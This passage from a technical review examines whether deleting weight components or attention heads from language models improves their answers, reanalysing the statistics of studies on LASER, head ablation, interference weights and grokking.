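Where the generic word is stored also depends on the architecture. In the main model, deleting the first feed-forward block instead of the second made the model predict τ with high probability. When Chen and colleagues replaced the second block with a single linear matrix, deleting either block helped, and deleting the first helped more. So even in a model this small, one cannot tell which block to delete just from knowing that some block stores a generic response.

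### A generic word inside a single matrix

Chen and colleagues also removed the feed-forward blocks altogether. The value matrix then has to store both the answers and the generic word, and they can end up in different singular directions, as the denoising account of LASER requires. Their third theorem covers the smallest case, with two inputs, each with its own correct answer, and a generic word that is correct with probability α for both. A matrix that starts at zero keeps the form

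W = β₁ (1, −1, 0)(1, −1)ᵀ + β₂ (1, 1, −2)(1, 1)ᵀ

throughout training, with the outputs in the order answer 1, answer 2, generic word. The β₁ piece tells the two inputs apart, and the β₂ piece moves the generic word against both answers. Training increases β₁ without limit and drives β₁ + 3β₂ towards ln((1 − α)/α), which is the lead that the correct answer should have over the generic word.

Suppose α = 0.3 and β₁ has reached 6. Then β₂ is about −1.72, and the logits for the first input are as follows.

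| | Answer 1 (correct) | Answer 2 | Generic word |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₁ piece (singular value 12) | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| β₂ piece (singular value 6) | −1.72 | −1.72 | 3.44 |
| Whole matrix | 4.28 | −7.72 | 3.44 |

The whole matrix assigns the correct answer a probability of 70% and the generic word 30%, as in the training data. Dropping the weaker piece raises the correct answer's probability to 99.8%. Chen and colleagues prove that as training time t grows, the generic word's probability under the truncated matrix shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, while under the whole matrix it stays at α. The proof requires α between 0.2 and 0.4, and in their experiments any value below 0.4 gave the same result.

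With more inputs, the generic word still occupies a single direction, but whether that direction has the smallest singular value depends on α. If it does not, dropping the components with the smallest singular values removes something else. This may partly explain why small singular components look like noise in some matrices but matter in others.

### The same pattern in GPT-2, Pythia and GSM8K

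To see whether pretrained models behave similarly, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the prompt "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to". The model's four most probable continuations were "Mary", "them", "the" and "John". Using LASER to reduce the rank of the feed-forward input matrices in three of the model's last four layers lowered the probabilities of "them" and "the" over a wide range of ranks.

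The Pythia models have public checkpoints from throughout training, so one can also see when each response appears. On 100 prompts like the one about Mary and John, the billion-weight model began to favour "the" after about 10 steps and the correct name only after about 2,000. At 14,000 steps the correct name was 2.3 times as probable as "the", and a cut to one feed-forward matrix raised this ratio to 12.3. The cut changed the five leading probabilities for the prompt "Madrid is located in" as follows.

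| | the | Spain | a | southern | northern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.499 | 0.079 | 0.069 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| After the cut | 0.027 | 0.300 | 0.002 | 0.044 | 0.046 |

As a control, we can exclude the generic words "the" and "a" here. The intact model's first choice is then already "Spain", with 18% of the remaining probability. After the cut, "Spain" has 31% of the remaining probability, while the shares of "southern" and "northern" barely change or fall. So for this prompt the cut did more than penalise two common words, though penalising them alone would have been enough to correct the answer.

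The intact model also named the country when left to continue, writing that Madrid is located "in the north of Spain", though it got the location within Spain wrong. Chen and colleagues note that a slightly longer prompt, "Madrid is located in the country of", produces "Spain" without any cut, so the cut was not needed to elicit the fact.

GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, is a harder test because the model must write out several steps. Chen and colleagues reduced one late feed-forward matrix to 2% of its rank and varied the number of worked examples in the prompt. The accuracies are percentages, first for the intact model and then for the reduced one.

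| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1 | 72.2 → 74.4 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 82.7 → 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 → 46.1 | 50.0 → 50.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 56.0 → 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 → 73.6 | 74.7 → 75.6 | 78.5 → 77.7 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

The test has 1,319 questions, so each score has a standard error of a little over one point, and only Phi-3's gain of 10.1 points is clearly larger than the noise. But the cut consistently helps with one or two examples and hurts with four or eight, and every model scores best when intact. Chen and colleagues suggest that the cut removes spurious associations. But adding a few examples to the prompt raises scores more than the cut does, which fits Sreeram and colleagues' view that such cuts mostly adapt a model to the format of a task. The intact Phi-3 gained 26.7 points from seven more examples,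 so it must already have been able to do the arithmetic.

### Connections that raise the average loss

In the recall task, the feed-forward block lowers the average loss, so training favours keeping it. Other weights remain after training even though they raise the average loss. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) attributes these weights to superposition, in which a model represents many more features, such as "this text is French", than its vectors have dimensions. The model then cannot give every feature a direction at right angles to all the others, so a later part that reads one feature also picks up traces of others. In effect, this connects unrelated features. Olah and colleagues trained two toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions from different random starts. The useful connections were clearly positive in both models, while the unwanted connections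 in one were unrelated to those in the other, as expected if they arise by accident.

Turner, Wu and Batson looked for such accidents in a one-layer language model trained on real text (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026). The model has 2.9 million weights, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 numbers. It has no rescaling step, so the effect of one unit on another along any direct path is a fixed number, an entry in a product of matrices. They call this number a virtual weight. For example, the virtual weight from input token i to the logit of token j is the dot product of the vector that i adds to the stream and the vector that the unembedding uses to score j.

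Individual neurons in the feed-forward block tend to respond to several unrelated things. Turner and colleagues therefore described the block with a transcoder, a wider network that approximates it using 4,096 features that are easier to interpret. The connections among tokens, positions, features and logits, called virtual weights, number about 331 million. They all derive from 2.9 million real weights, so training cannot set each one separately.

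They measured two properties of a virtual weight. Effectiveness is how far its removal would change the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. More exactly, it is an estimate of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, with and without the weight. For a virtual weight w that leads from a source with activation s to the logit of token j, which has probability pⱼ,

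effectiveness = ½ w² × the average of s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

Helpfulness is the average change in loss when the weight is removed. At a single position in the text, the change is

ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if j is the correct next token

and the same expression without the final "+ sw" if it is not. If the average is positive, the weight helps the model, because the loss rises without it. If it is negative, the weight is harmful. Interference weights are the virtual weights between interpretable units that are either harmful or irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

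Turner and colleagues' main example comes from the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which the token "IN" precedes a final "E". The largest direct connection from "IN" to the logits leads to "utions". This weight can only do harm, because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set. But it has very little effect, because other paths through the model greatly lower the logit of "utions". It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When they sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the leading group, and "T" came first and "E" second.

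The formula shows why such a weight can survive training. Suppose it adds 2 to the logit of a wrong token (the numbers are invented). Removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.0009 nats if that token has a probability of 0.001, and by 0.30 nats if the probability is 0.3. Training corrects the weight in proportion to the wrong token's probability, so it corrects a connection like "IN" to "utions" only slightly. A correction would also disturb other connections that share the same 256 dimensions.

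Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights from across the model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on fresh text. Removing 70% of them raised the loss of 3.38 nats by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The great majority of the most effective weights were helpful, and within each type of connection the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed together, so effectiveness alone cannot identify the harmful ones.

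They also drew a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights and measured the effect of each over a billion tokens. The helpful effects add up to 1.44 × 10⁻⁴ nats and the harmful ones to 1.12 × 10⁻⁵, about a thirteenth as much. About 3,000 of the sampled weights are harmful, and on average each raises the loss by about four billionths of a nat. If the effects added up, lowering the loss by 0.01 nats would mean finding and removing nearly three million average harmful weights. This couldn't be done by deleting parts of the original model, because a virtual weight is a product of matrices that also carry thousands of other connections.

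### How large a gain to expect

Turner and colleagues report that a single virtual weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, even when its average effect over all text is clearly positive. The feed-forward block in the recall task is an extreme case. It lowers the loss by more than one nat on the training mixture but raises it by about 0.67 nats on the half of the cases where y is correct.

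Components that supply generic words in pretrained models also seem to be useful overall. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) describes a small set of weights that predicts the next token from the current one alone. Deleting this set damaged general language modelling about as much as deleting a slightly larger set chosen for its importance to the model's predictions. Deleting a random set of the same size had almost no effect. Without the bigram weights, the models repeated a single frequent token, so the deletion did not reveal better answers from the rest of the network.

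Suppose that deleting a component would lower the loss by 2 nats on one token in 10,000 and raise it by 0.001 nats on all the others. The average loss would rise by about 0.0008 nats, so training favors keeping the component, even though deleting it would lower the loss by 2 nats per token on a benchmark made up of the rare cases. Nguyen and colleagues prove a similar result for a small attention model, in which training reaches the joint optimum for two conflicting tasks but leaves a head whose removal improves performance on one task and worsens it on the other.

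LASER's cut to GPT-J lowers loss by 0.73 nats on CounterFact and raises it by about 0.04 nats on ordinary text. On a mixture of the two, the cut would lower average loss only if more than about 5% of the tokens were like CounterFact answers.

Deleting a component of a well-trained model should help very little on ordinary text, because training would push strongly to change any single component that did much harm on average. The gain can be large on a narrow task, especially if the model often ranks one generic response just above the correct answer, as it did with "the" and "Spain". The gain should shrink when the prompt already rules out the generic response, and the same deletion should make the model worse in contexts where that response is correct.

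## Removing attention heads to raise a task score

Nguyen and colleagues searched three language models for small sets of attention heads whose removal improves the score on a given task without further training, a problem they call capability enhancement localization. Bair and colleagues had done the reverse, looking for heads whose removal destroys an ability. Nguyen and colleagues found a helpful set for every model and task they tried. Removing it raised accuracy by between 1.3 and 13.1 percentage points on questions they had not used to choose the heads.

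### Choosing the heads

SmolLM3 and Qwen2.5-3B have 576 heads each, and Llama-3.2-3B has 672. Nguyen and colleagues tested them on short calculations (Arithmetic), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), choosing the most plausible continuation of a text (HellaSwag) and writing short Python programs (MBPP). For each model and task they set aside a discovery set of 2,000 questions, or 374 for MBPP, and searched in two stages:

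1. Zero the output of one head at a time and measure the accuracy. Keep the ten heads whose removal gives the best results.
2. Try every pair and every trio among those ten, which makes 165 sets, and choose the best set of one, two or three heads.

If two sets raise accuracy equally, the search prefers the one that spoils fewer correct answers.

Nguyen and colleagues then ran the intact and reduced models on a separate test set, because the best of the 741 candidates for SmolLM3 and Qwen, or the 837 for Llama, could have scored highest by chance.

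The search can also miss helpful sets, as they point out. Suppose two heads do the same harmful thing, so that removing either one alone changes nothing. Neither would reach the final ten, and the search would never try removing both. If the search had found nothing for some task, a helpful set might still have existed.

### Could the gains be noise?

The largest gain was SmolLM3's on Arithmetic, from 70.4% to 83.5%, but many others were only one or two points. A model that solves half of MBPP's 500 test problems has a standard error of 2.2 points. Two models tested on the same problems have correlated scores, because a problem that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If the scores were independent, the difference between them would have a standard error of 3.2 points, and a gain of 1.6 points could easily be chance. The correlation makes that standard error smaller, and *Measuring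 all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) argues that comparing two models question by question can reveal differences several times smaller than comparing their totals can.

Let b be the number of answers that the removal fixed and c the number that it broke. If the removal makes the model neither better nor worse, each changed answer is as likely to be a fix as a break, like the toss of a coin. The difference b − c then has a standard deviation of √(b + c), so we can compute

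z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

In this test, called McNemar's test, chance alone takes z beyond 1.96 in either direction about one time in twenty. The formula leaves out questions that both models answered correctly or both answered incorrectly, because they carry no information about a difference. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives this reason for using the test. When only a few answers change, z makes the difference look slightly more significant than it is. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) therefore calculates the exact coin-toss probabilities. In its example of 8 fixes and 1 break, z is 2.3, which corresponds to a probability of about 2%, but the exact probability is 3.9%.

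SmolLM3 gained 1.6 points on MBPP, a net 8 answers out of 500. How strong this evidence is depends on how many answers the removal changed. If it fixed 28 and broke 20, z is only about 1.2, and luck would often produce a result like this. If it fixed 9 and broke 1, z is about 2.5, and even an exact test gives only a 2% probability of a result this lopsided by luck.

Nguyen and colleagues do not report b or c in the main text or the appendix, although their search counts broken answers on the discovery set to settle ties. However, the accuracies put a lower limit on z. The intact SmolLM3 got 296 of the 1,000 calculations wrong, so the removal fixed at most 296 answers. Since the net gain was 131, it broke at most 165. At most 461 answers therefore changed, and z is at least 131/√461, or about 6.1. The last column below gives this lower limit for all twelve results.

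| Model and task | Accuracy (%) | Test questions | Net answers gained | Lowest possible z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, Arithmetic | 70.4 → 83.5 | 1,000 | 131 | 6.1 |
| SmolLM3, BoolQ | 82.6 → 84.9 | 3,270 | 77 | 2.4 |
| SmolLM3, HellaSwag | 75.8 → 77.1 | 10,042 | 130 | 1.9 |
| SmolLM3, MBPP | 50.4 → 52.0 | 500 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Arithmetic | 89.5 → 90.9 | 1,000 | 14 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, BoolQ | 80.2 → 82.4 | 3,270 | 70 | 2.0 |
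| Qwen2.5-3B, HellaSwag | 75.0 → 76.7 | 10,042 | 164 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MBPP | 60.4 → 62.2 | 500 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Arithmetic | 68.0 → 74.3 | 1,000 | 63 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, BoolQ | 78.7 → 81.3 | 3,270 | 83 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HellaSwag | 71.6 → 73.8 | 10,042 | 215 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MBPP | 47.8 → 53.0 | 500 | 26 | 1.2 |

Seven of the gains have z values above 1.96 even in the worst case. That case assumes that removing the heads corrected every mistake the intact model made, so the actual z values must be higher. Two more gains are very probably real. SmolLM3's gain on HellaSwag would have a z value below 1.96 only if the removal changed more than 43% of the answers, and Llama's gain on MBPP only if it changed more than 35%.

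Figures for compressed models are a rough guide to how many answers we would expect to change when a model loses a few heads. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compression often changes 5% or more of the answers while accuracy moves by two points or less. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 1,707 published evaluations and found 145 in which compression left the accuracy exactly the same. In half of those, more than 7% of the answers had switched between right and wrong, and in the most extreme case 34% had.

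If 7% of answers changed, the last three gains would not be significant. The z-scores would be about 1.7 for Qwen on Arithmetic, 1.5 for Qwen on MBPP and 1.4 for SmolLM3 on MBPP. The gains would be significant only if the removals changed no more than about 5%, 4% and 3% of the answers, respectively. They may well be noise, since all three scores would rise by chance one time in eight even if the removals had no effect.

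### Picking the best head on the test problems

An earlier study of mathematical reasoning shows why the separate test set was needed. In *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) deleted heads one at a time from four models and tested each reduced model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems in seven subjects. They report that deleting one head in layer 15 of a model with 1.5 billion weights raised its accuracy on counting and probability by 16%. They identified this head on the same problems they used to measure the gain.

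The scores for that subject move in steps of about 2.6 points, which implies that it has about 38 problems. The gain is therefore at most about six problems. They tried 48 heads in this model. Suppose that each deletion changes eight of the 38 answers at random. The net change then has a standard deviation of √8, or about 2.8 answers, and the best of 48 deletions would typically gain about six. So we would expect a gain of this size from luck. They could also pick the most striking of seven subjects, which makes a lucky gain of this size even more likely.

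Their geometry results suggest another problem. They deleted each of the 12 heads in layer 21 in turn, and 11 of the deletions raised the geometry score while the other left it unchanged. It is hard to believe that nearly every head in a layer harms geometry. Perhaps the intact model happened to miss a few problems that it could have got either right or wrong, and almost any disturbance could have changed some of those answers to correct ones. The average improvement was only about two problems out of 41. In contrast, deleting head 3 in the first layer brought accuracy close to zero in several models.

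SPRINT is a system trained to choose which attention heads to delete for each new question, and its training and test problems were kept separate. It deletes a different head for each of N attempts and beat random sampling for nearly every N on MATH500 and GSM8K. But the scoring counts a question as solved if any of the N attempts is correct, and identifying the correct attempt requires the answer key. The deletions may have made the attempts more varied without improving the model's reasoning. Even with N = 1, SPRINT chooses a deletion for each question, which differs from finding one set of heads that lowers performance across the whole task.

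With a larger test and a strict threshold, the effect of removing one head looks real but small. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig studied an English-French translation model and deleted, one at a time, the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder, the part that reads the English sentence. Only eight deletions changed translation quality significantly, and four of those improved it. The significance threshold was 1%, so if no head affected quality, one would expect about one significant change by chance, and about 0.5 significant improvements. The largest improvement was 0.24 points on the BLEU scale, which measures overlap with human translations, compared with the intact model's score of 36.05.

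Michel and colleagues repeated the deletions on a second test set with a different kind of text. The effects of deleting each head on the two sets had a correlation above 0.5, so a head's effect is partly a stable property of the model.

### Did the models gain an ability?

The intact models in the 2026 experiments could already do their tasks. SmolLM3 solved 704 of the 1,000 calculations before it lost any heads. On HellaSwag, where guessing among the four continuations would score 25%, the lowest score of an intact model was 71.6%. Removing heads made the models more reliable at these tasks. This fits the idea that some heads interfere with a computation that works without them, but it doesn't show that removing heads exposed an ability the intact models had failed to display.

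Some of the gains may have causes other than better use of an ability. On BoolQ, removing heads may have changed how readily the model answers "yes". On Arithmetic, the reduced model may write more of its answers in a form that the marking program accepts. SmolLM3 can work through a problem in writing before it answers, but Nguyen and colleagues switched this mode off for the tests. Switching it on might have raised the arithmetic score by more than removing heads did, which would make removing heads one of several ways to get better results from the same model.

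The paper does not list the chosen heads, show which answers changed, or compare the chosen sets with random sets of the same size, all of which would help to decide between these explanations. It also replaces the heads' outputs with zeros rather than averages, so part of the effect may come from the zeros, as Li and Janson's experiments suggest.

Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that helpful removals exist for every model and task. They say they have not adequately tested how stable the choice of heads is, so a different sample of discovery questions might lead to different heads and a different gain. They also note that an ablation measures the effect of removing heads but does not show what those heads compute.

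### A head that carries a compromise

Nguyen and colleagues study a very small attention model with three heads and explain why successful training leaves in place a head that harms a task. The model learns two tasks that require it to use the same piece of information in conflicting ways.

Let U, V and W each be +1 or −1, chosen by coin toss. In task A, the model receives (U, V, 0) and should answer 3V. In task B, it receives (U, 0, W) and should answer 2U + 3W. (The theorem allows other positive numbers in place of 2 and 3.) The model can only multiply each input by a coefficient and add the results. It can use a coefficient of 3 for both V and W, since V matters only in task A and W only in task B. But task A requires a coefficient of 0 for U, while task B requires 2.

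The risk on a task is the average squared error. If the coefficient for U is w and the other two are correct, the risk is w² on task A and (w − 2)² on task B. Training weights the tasks equally, and the average of the two risks is lowest at w = 1. Suppose a single head supplies this coefficient and nothing else, and we delete that head.

| | Coefficient for U | Risk on task A | Risk on task B | Average risk |
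|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Without the head | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The reduced model solves task A perfectly. It uses the coefficient for V that another head already supplied in the intact model, so in this small model the deletion does uncover a latent capability. Deleting the head hurts task B three times as much as it helps task A, which explains why training kept it.

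This depends on how training divides the coefficients among the heads, since the best solution fixes only their totals. If each head supplied a third of every coefficient, deleting one head would leave 2/3 for U and 2 for each of V and W. The risk would then rise from 1 to 1.44 on task A and to 2.78 on task B. Nguyen and colleagues therefore had to prove that training gives each coefficient to a single head.

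The reason is that small contributions grow slowly at first and then very suddenly. A head's contribution to a coefficient is roughly the product of four trainable numbers, one each from its query, key, value and output matrices. All of them start close to zero. Training changes each number at a rate proportional to the product of the other three. If all four equal u, then for the coefficient of U in this example the growth follows

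du/dt = u³, which gives u² = 1 / (1/u₀² − 2t)

where u₀ is the starting value. The formula reaches infinity at t = 1/(2u₀²), though in practice growth stops once the coefficient is right. Suppose one head starts at 0.012 and another at 0.010. The first takes off at about t = 3,470 and the second would take off at t = 5,000. When the first head takes off, the second has grown only to 0.018, and its contribution, the fourth power of that, is about one ten-millionth. The first head then supplies the whole coefficient. No error remains to drive the growth of the second, so it stays small for good.

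The proof must handle starting values that differ in size and sign. If the product of a head's four numbers starts negative, the smallest number must pass through zero before the head's contribution can grow in the right direction, which delays that head. The theorem holds when the random starting values and the training steps are small enough. If the starting values are of order α, the losing heads' contributions remain of order α⁴ throughout training.

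A deletion works as in the table when the head that wins U wins neither V nor W. All three heads start from the same random distribution, so each is equally likely to win a given coefficient, and the winners for U, V and W are independent. The winner of V differs from the winner of U with probability 2/3, and so does the winner of W, so the deletion works with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

The 4/9 probability is a conservative estimate for an improvement on task A. Task A does not use W, so deleting a head that carries both U and W improves it as much as deleting one that carries only U. The only requirement is that a different head carries V, which has a probability of 2/3. Deleting a head that carries both U and W would do more damage to task B, raising its risk from 1 to 13.

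### How far the theory carries over

The small model is much more limited than a language model, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. They supply the features in advance, prevent them from interacting, and train on the exact average risk with no noise. The conflict arises because the features can't interact. A zero in the third position of the input always means task A, and a zero in the second always means task B. A model that could use this clue would ignore U in one task and use it in the other, and its risk would be zero on both.

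A language model can usually detect from the prompt whether it has to write Python or answer a question about a passage. The theory could explain the gains in the real models only if those models could not adjust some head to the task, or if training stopped before they learned to. Either is possible, since the heads process a wide variety of text. But Nguyen and colleagues say that their theorem does not identify the cause of the gains on the four benchmarks.

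According to the theory, removing a head that carries a compromise should harm some other task, and in the small model the harm exceeds the benefit. The experiments measured each reduced model only on the task the search had used to choose its heads. An easy first test would be to run all twelve reduced models on all four tasks, although the harmed task could be outside these four.

### Removals where the conflict was known in advance

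Several earlier studies started from a particular conflict and then looked for the heads responsible. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models prompts full of wrong examples. In one of their datasets, the model sees a list of objects with labels such as "sport", "animal" and "plant/vegetable", and has to label a new object. When the examples consistently labeled vegetables "sport", the model tended to label "beet" as "sport" too.

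Over 14 real classification datasets, GPT-J averaged 65.5% accuracy with correct examples and 37.4% with wrong ones. The scoring corrects for a general preference for one label. With two labels, an answer counts as correct if the correct label is more probable than it typically is across the dataset. Zeroing all attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy with wrong examples to 47.6% and lowered accuracy with correct ones by only about a point. Zeroing the late feed-forward blocks instead made almost no difference, so the heads seemed to be responsible.

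Halawi and colleagues then looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new object. They called these false induction heads. They chose the five strongest, about 1% of GPT-J's heads, using only the artificial dataset with the vegetables. Deleting them closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between correct and wrong examples on the 14 real datasets, with little loss when the examples were correct. Deleting five random heads barely helped.

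This is better evidence about what particular heads do than the benchmark gains are. The experimenters had a reason to suspect these heads before removing any, chose them on a different task, and included a random control. They also found that, on the artificial dataset, the five heads raised the wrong label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. For random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04.

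The intact GPT-J can evidently classify these texts, because it does so when the examples are correct. The deletion weakens its tendency to follow the examples. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the user wants, since someone who labels vegetables as "sport" may be defining a code. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) warns that zeroing false induction heads, or related heads identified in the paper, could damage useful abilities, because these heads help with a cipher and base-8 addition.

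The same question arises when a prompt contradicts what the model has memorised. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) told models that "The capital of France is Rome" and then asked for the capital of France. They found that some heads in late layers push the output towards the memorised answer, Paris, and others push it towards the answer in the prompt. To score a head, they ran the prompt again with the false capital masked, inserted the head's output from that run into the normal run, and measured how the balance between the two answers shifted.

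Deleting the heads that favour the prompt raised the average share of memorised answers across eight models from 49.7% to 93.7%. Deleting the heads that favour memory raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. Both answers were therefore available in the intact models, and the deletions changed which one the models gave more often. The first deletion would look like a large gain in knowledge on a test that scores the memorised answer as correct, but a large loss on a test of faithfulness to the prompt.

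Jin and colleagues also tested whether a simple instruction could have the same effect as deleting heads. For Llama 2 with seven billion weights, telling the model to rely on the prompt raised the share of answers about capitals that followed the prompt from 53.7% to 96.6%, almost as much as deletion did (97.4%). But telling it to rely on memory lowered the share of memorised answers from 46.3% to 36.0%, while deletion raised it to 98.1%. At least for these models, deletion brought out memorised answers that a plain instruction did not.

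The heads found using questions about capitals also influenced answers about official languages, countries and continents, though often less strongly. In GPT-2 XL, the share of memorised answers rose from 42.2% to 74.4% for languages but only from 37.2% to 50.9% for countries. On more ordinary questions with retrieved passages, deleting heads raised recall of correct answers by an average of 6.2%. Jin and colleagues did not test what else the models lost. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studied contradictions between memorised facts and again traced the conflict to heads in the last few layers, in proportions that varied between models.

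Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, looked for conflicts between languages. They took XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads, and trained it further on English examples of two tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and labelling words by part of speech. They estimated how much each head helps or harms accuracy in each language using its Shapley value, which is the average change in accuracy from switching the head on, taken over many random selections of the other heads. Unlike the effect of deleting a single head, this value partly accounts for how heads work together. For each language, they deleted every head that was very probably harmful on 512 examples, then tested the pruned model on new sentences.

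Deleting four to nine heads raised accuracy on the sentence-pair task by an average of 1.59 points across 15 languages. The gains were significant in 12 of the 15 languages, using a paired test on 5,000 sentence pairs per language. Deleting random heads usually lowered accuracy. The largest gain overall was in labelling Chinese words, where deleting 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. Deleting 18 random heads also raised it, to 55.3% on average, so about two fifths of the gain did not depend on which heads were deleted.

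Interference between languages may not be the whole explanation either. Accuracy on the sentence-pair task also rose in English, from 84.1% to 85.1%, even though the model had just been trained on that task in English. Removing the heads that Held and Yang chose with English examples also raised accuracy in Chinese from 73.5% to 76.3%, compared with 77.2% for heads chosen for Chinese. They trace much of this to one head in layer six, which seemed to help in Swahili and to harm the other 14 languages. If so, deleting it should have lowered accuracy in Swahili, but deleting the heads chosen with English examples lowered it only from 63.4% to 63.3%, or about five sentence pairs out of 5,000.

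## Models known in advance to contain the ability

Researchers know what some small models compute, either because they worked it out from the weights or because they put the computation there themselves. If such a model improves after they remove a component, they can check whether the ability was already there. They can't check this when an ordinary language model improves after losing some attention heads, because they don't know what the intact model was computing.

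### Correct addition hidden behind memorised answers

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112, subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the model on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

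The model memorised the training pairs within about 1,400 epochs (passes through those pairs). Its solution then resembled a lookup table, with an answer for every training pair and none for any other. It kept failing on unseen sums for thousands of epochs. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, its loss on unseen sums suddenly dropped, and it ended up answering nearly all of them correctly. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

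The finished model adds by rotation. For a frequency k, it represents each number a as an angle of a × k/113 full turns. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a shift of 113 makes no difference because it is a whole number of turns. The embedding supplies the sine and cosine of each angle, and the attention heads and the feed-forward block combine them using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113

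Each candidate answer c then gets a logit proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. The model adds up these cosines for five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), because with only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one.

| Frequency | Correct answer | Wrong by 8 | Wrong by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
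| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Sum | 3.00 | −0.41 | 1.30 |

The evidence for this solution does not depend on removing components. The matrix from the feed-forward neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five key frequencies. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a single frequency.

Nanda and colleagues went back to earlier stages of training to find out when the rotation solution appeared. They used a Fourier transform to write the model's logits for all 12,769 pairs as a sum of waves, then deleted everything except a constant and the 20 waves that belong to the key frequencies. They called the loss after this deletion the restricted loss. It began to fall after epoch 1,400, while the intact model's loss on unseen sums stayed flat until about epoch 9,400. So for about 8,000 epochs the model contained a growing version of the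 rotation solution that did not yet determine its answers to unseen sums.

The opposite deletion, removing only the key frequencies, supports this reading. With those frequencies removed, the loss on the training pairs rose over the same period, so the model was coming to rely on rotation even for sums it had memorised.

One objection is that the deletion acts on the model's outputs, not its weights, and that it adds information. Specifying five of the 56 frequencies takes only about 22 bits, but the deletion also mixes the outputs for pairs with the same sum, which builds in part of the solution. Suppose the model were only a lookup table that gave a logit of 20 to the correct answer on training pairs and a logit of zero to everything else. About 30% of the pairs with any given sum are training pairs, so the deletion would spread some of their logit to the unseen pairs. The correct answer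 for an unseen pair would get a logit of about 20 × 0.3 × 11/113, or 0.6, and would nearly always have the highest logit. Accuracy after the deletion could therefore be high in a model that had learned no rotation.

The restricted loss is more reliable because it depends on how far the correct answer's score exceeds the others. For this lookup table it would be about 4.2, compared with 4.7 for guessing. The restricted loss also stayed high until the model had finished memorising, so its later fall must reflect something else the model learned.

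In the finished model, the same deletion lowered the loss by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, but the model already gave almost no wrong answers. By then, training had removed most of the memorised solution. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step and so favours the rotation solution, because it needs smaller weights. Their models did not grok without weight decay or something similar.

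Later work confirms that the choice of frequencies matters, but the result does not extend to every task. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared the strongest frequencies with random ones in networks that add modulo 31, and found that the networks rely on a small set of frequencies. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) also applied the deletion to subtraction. With only the key frequencies, the loss was about 5 × 10⁻⁸ for addition but 0.71 for subtraction, much worse than the intact model's. Subtraction also needed some of the weaker frequencies.

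### Counting letters under a wrapper

In grokking, a model has the ability before it shows it. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower task, can make a model stop showing an ability it used to show. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this with models that count letters. They used Tracr, a tool that translates a program into transformer weights, to give one model a procedure for counting the letter "a". They trained another, a transformer with three million weights, on five counting and position tasks, using strings from an artificial grammar. Labels at the start of each string specify the task and the letter.

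They then fine-tuned the models to count "b". They planted a shortcut in some of the fine-tuning data by making every string contain exactly one more "b" than "a". When only 0.1% of the counting examples in the original training were about "b", the fine-tuned model did well on "b" only where the shortcut held. Its accuracy on "a" fell quickly.

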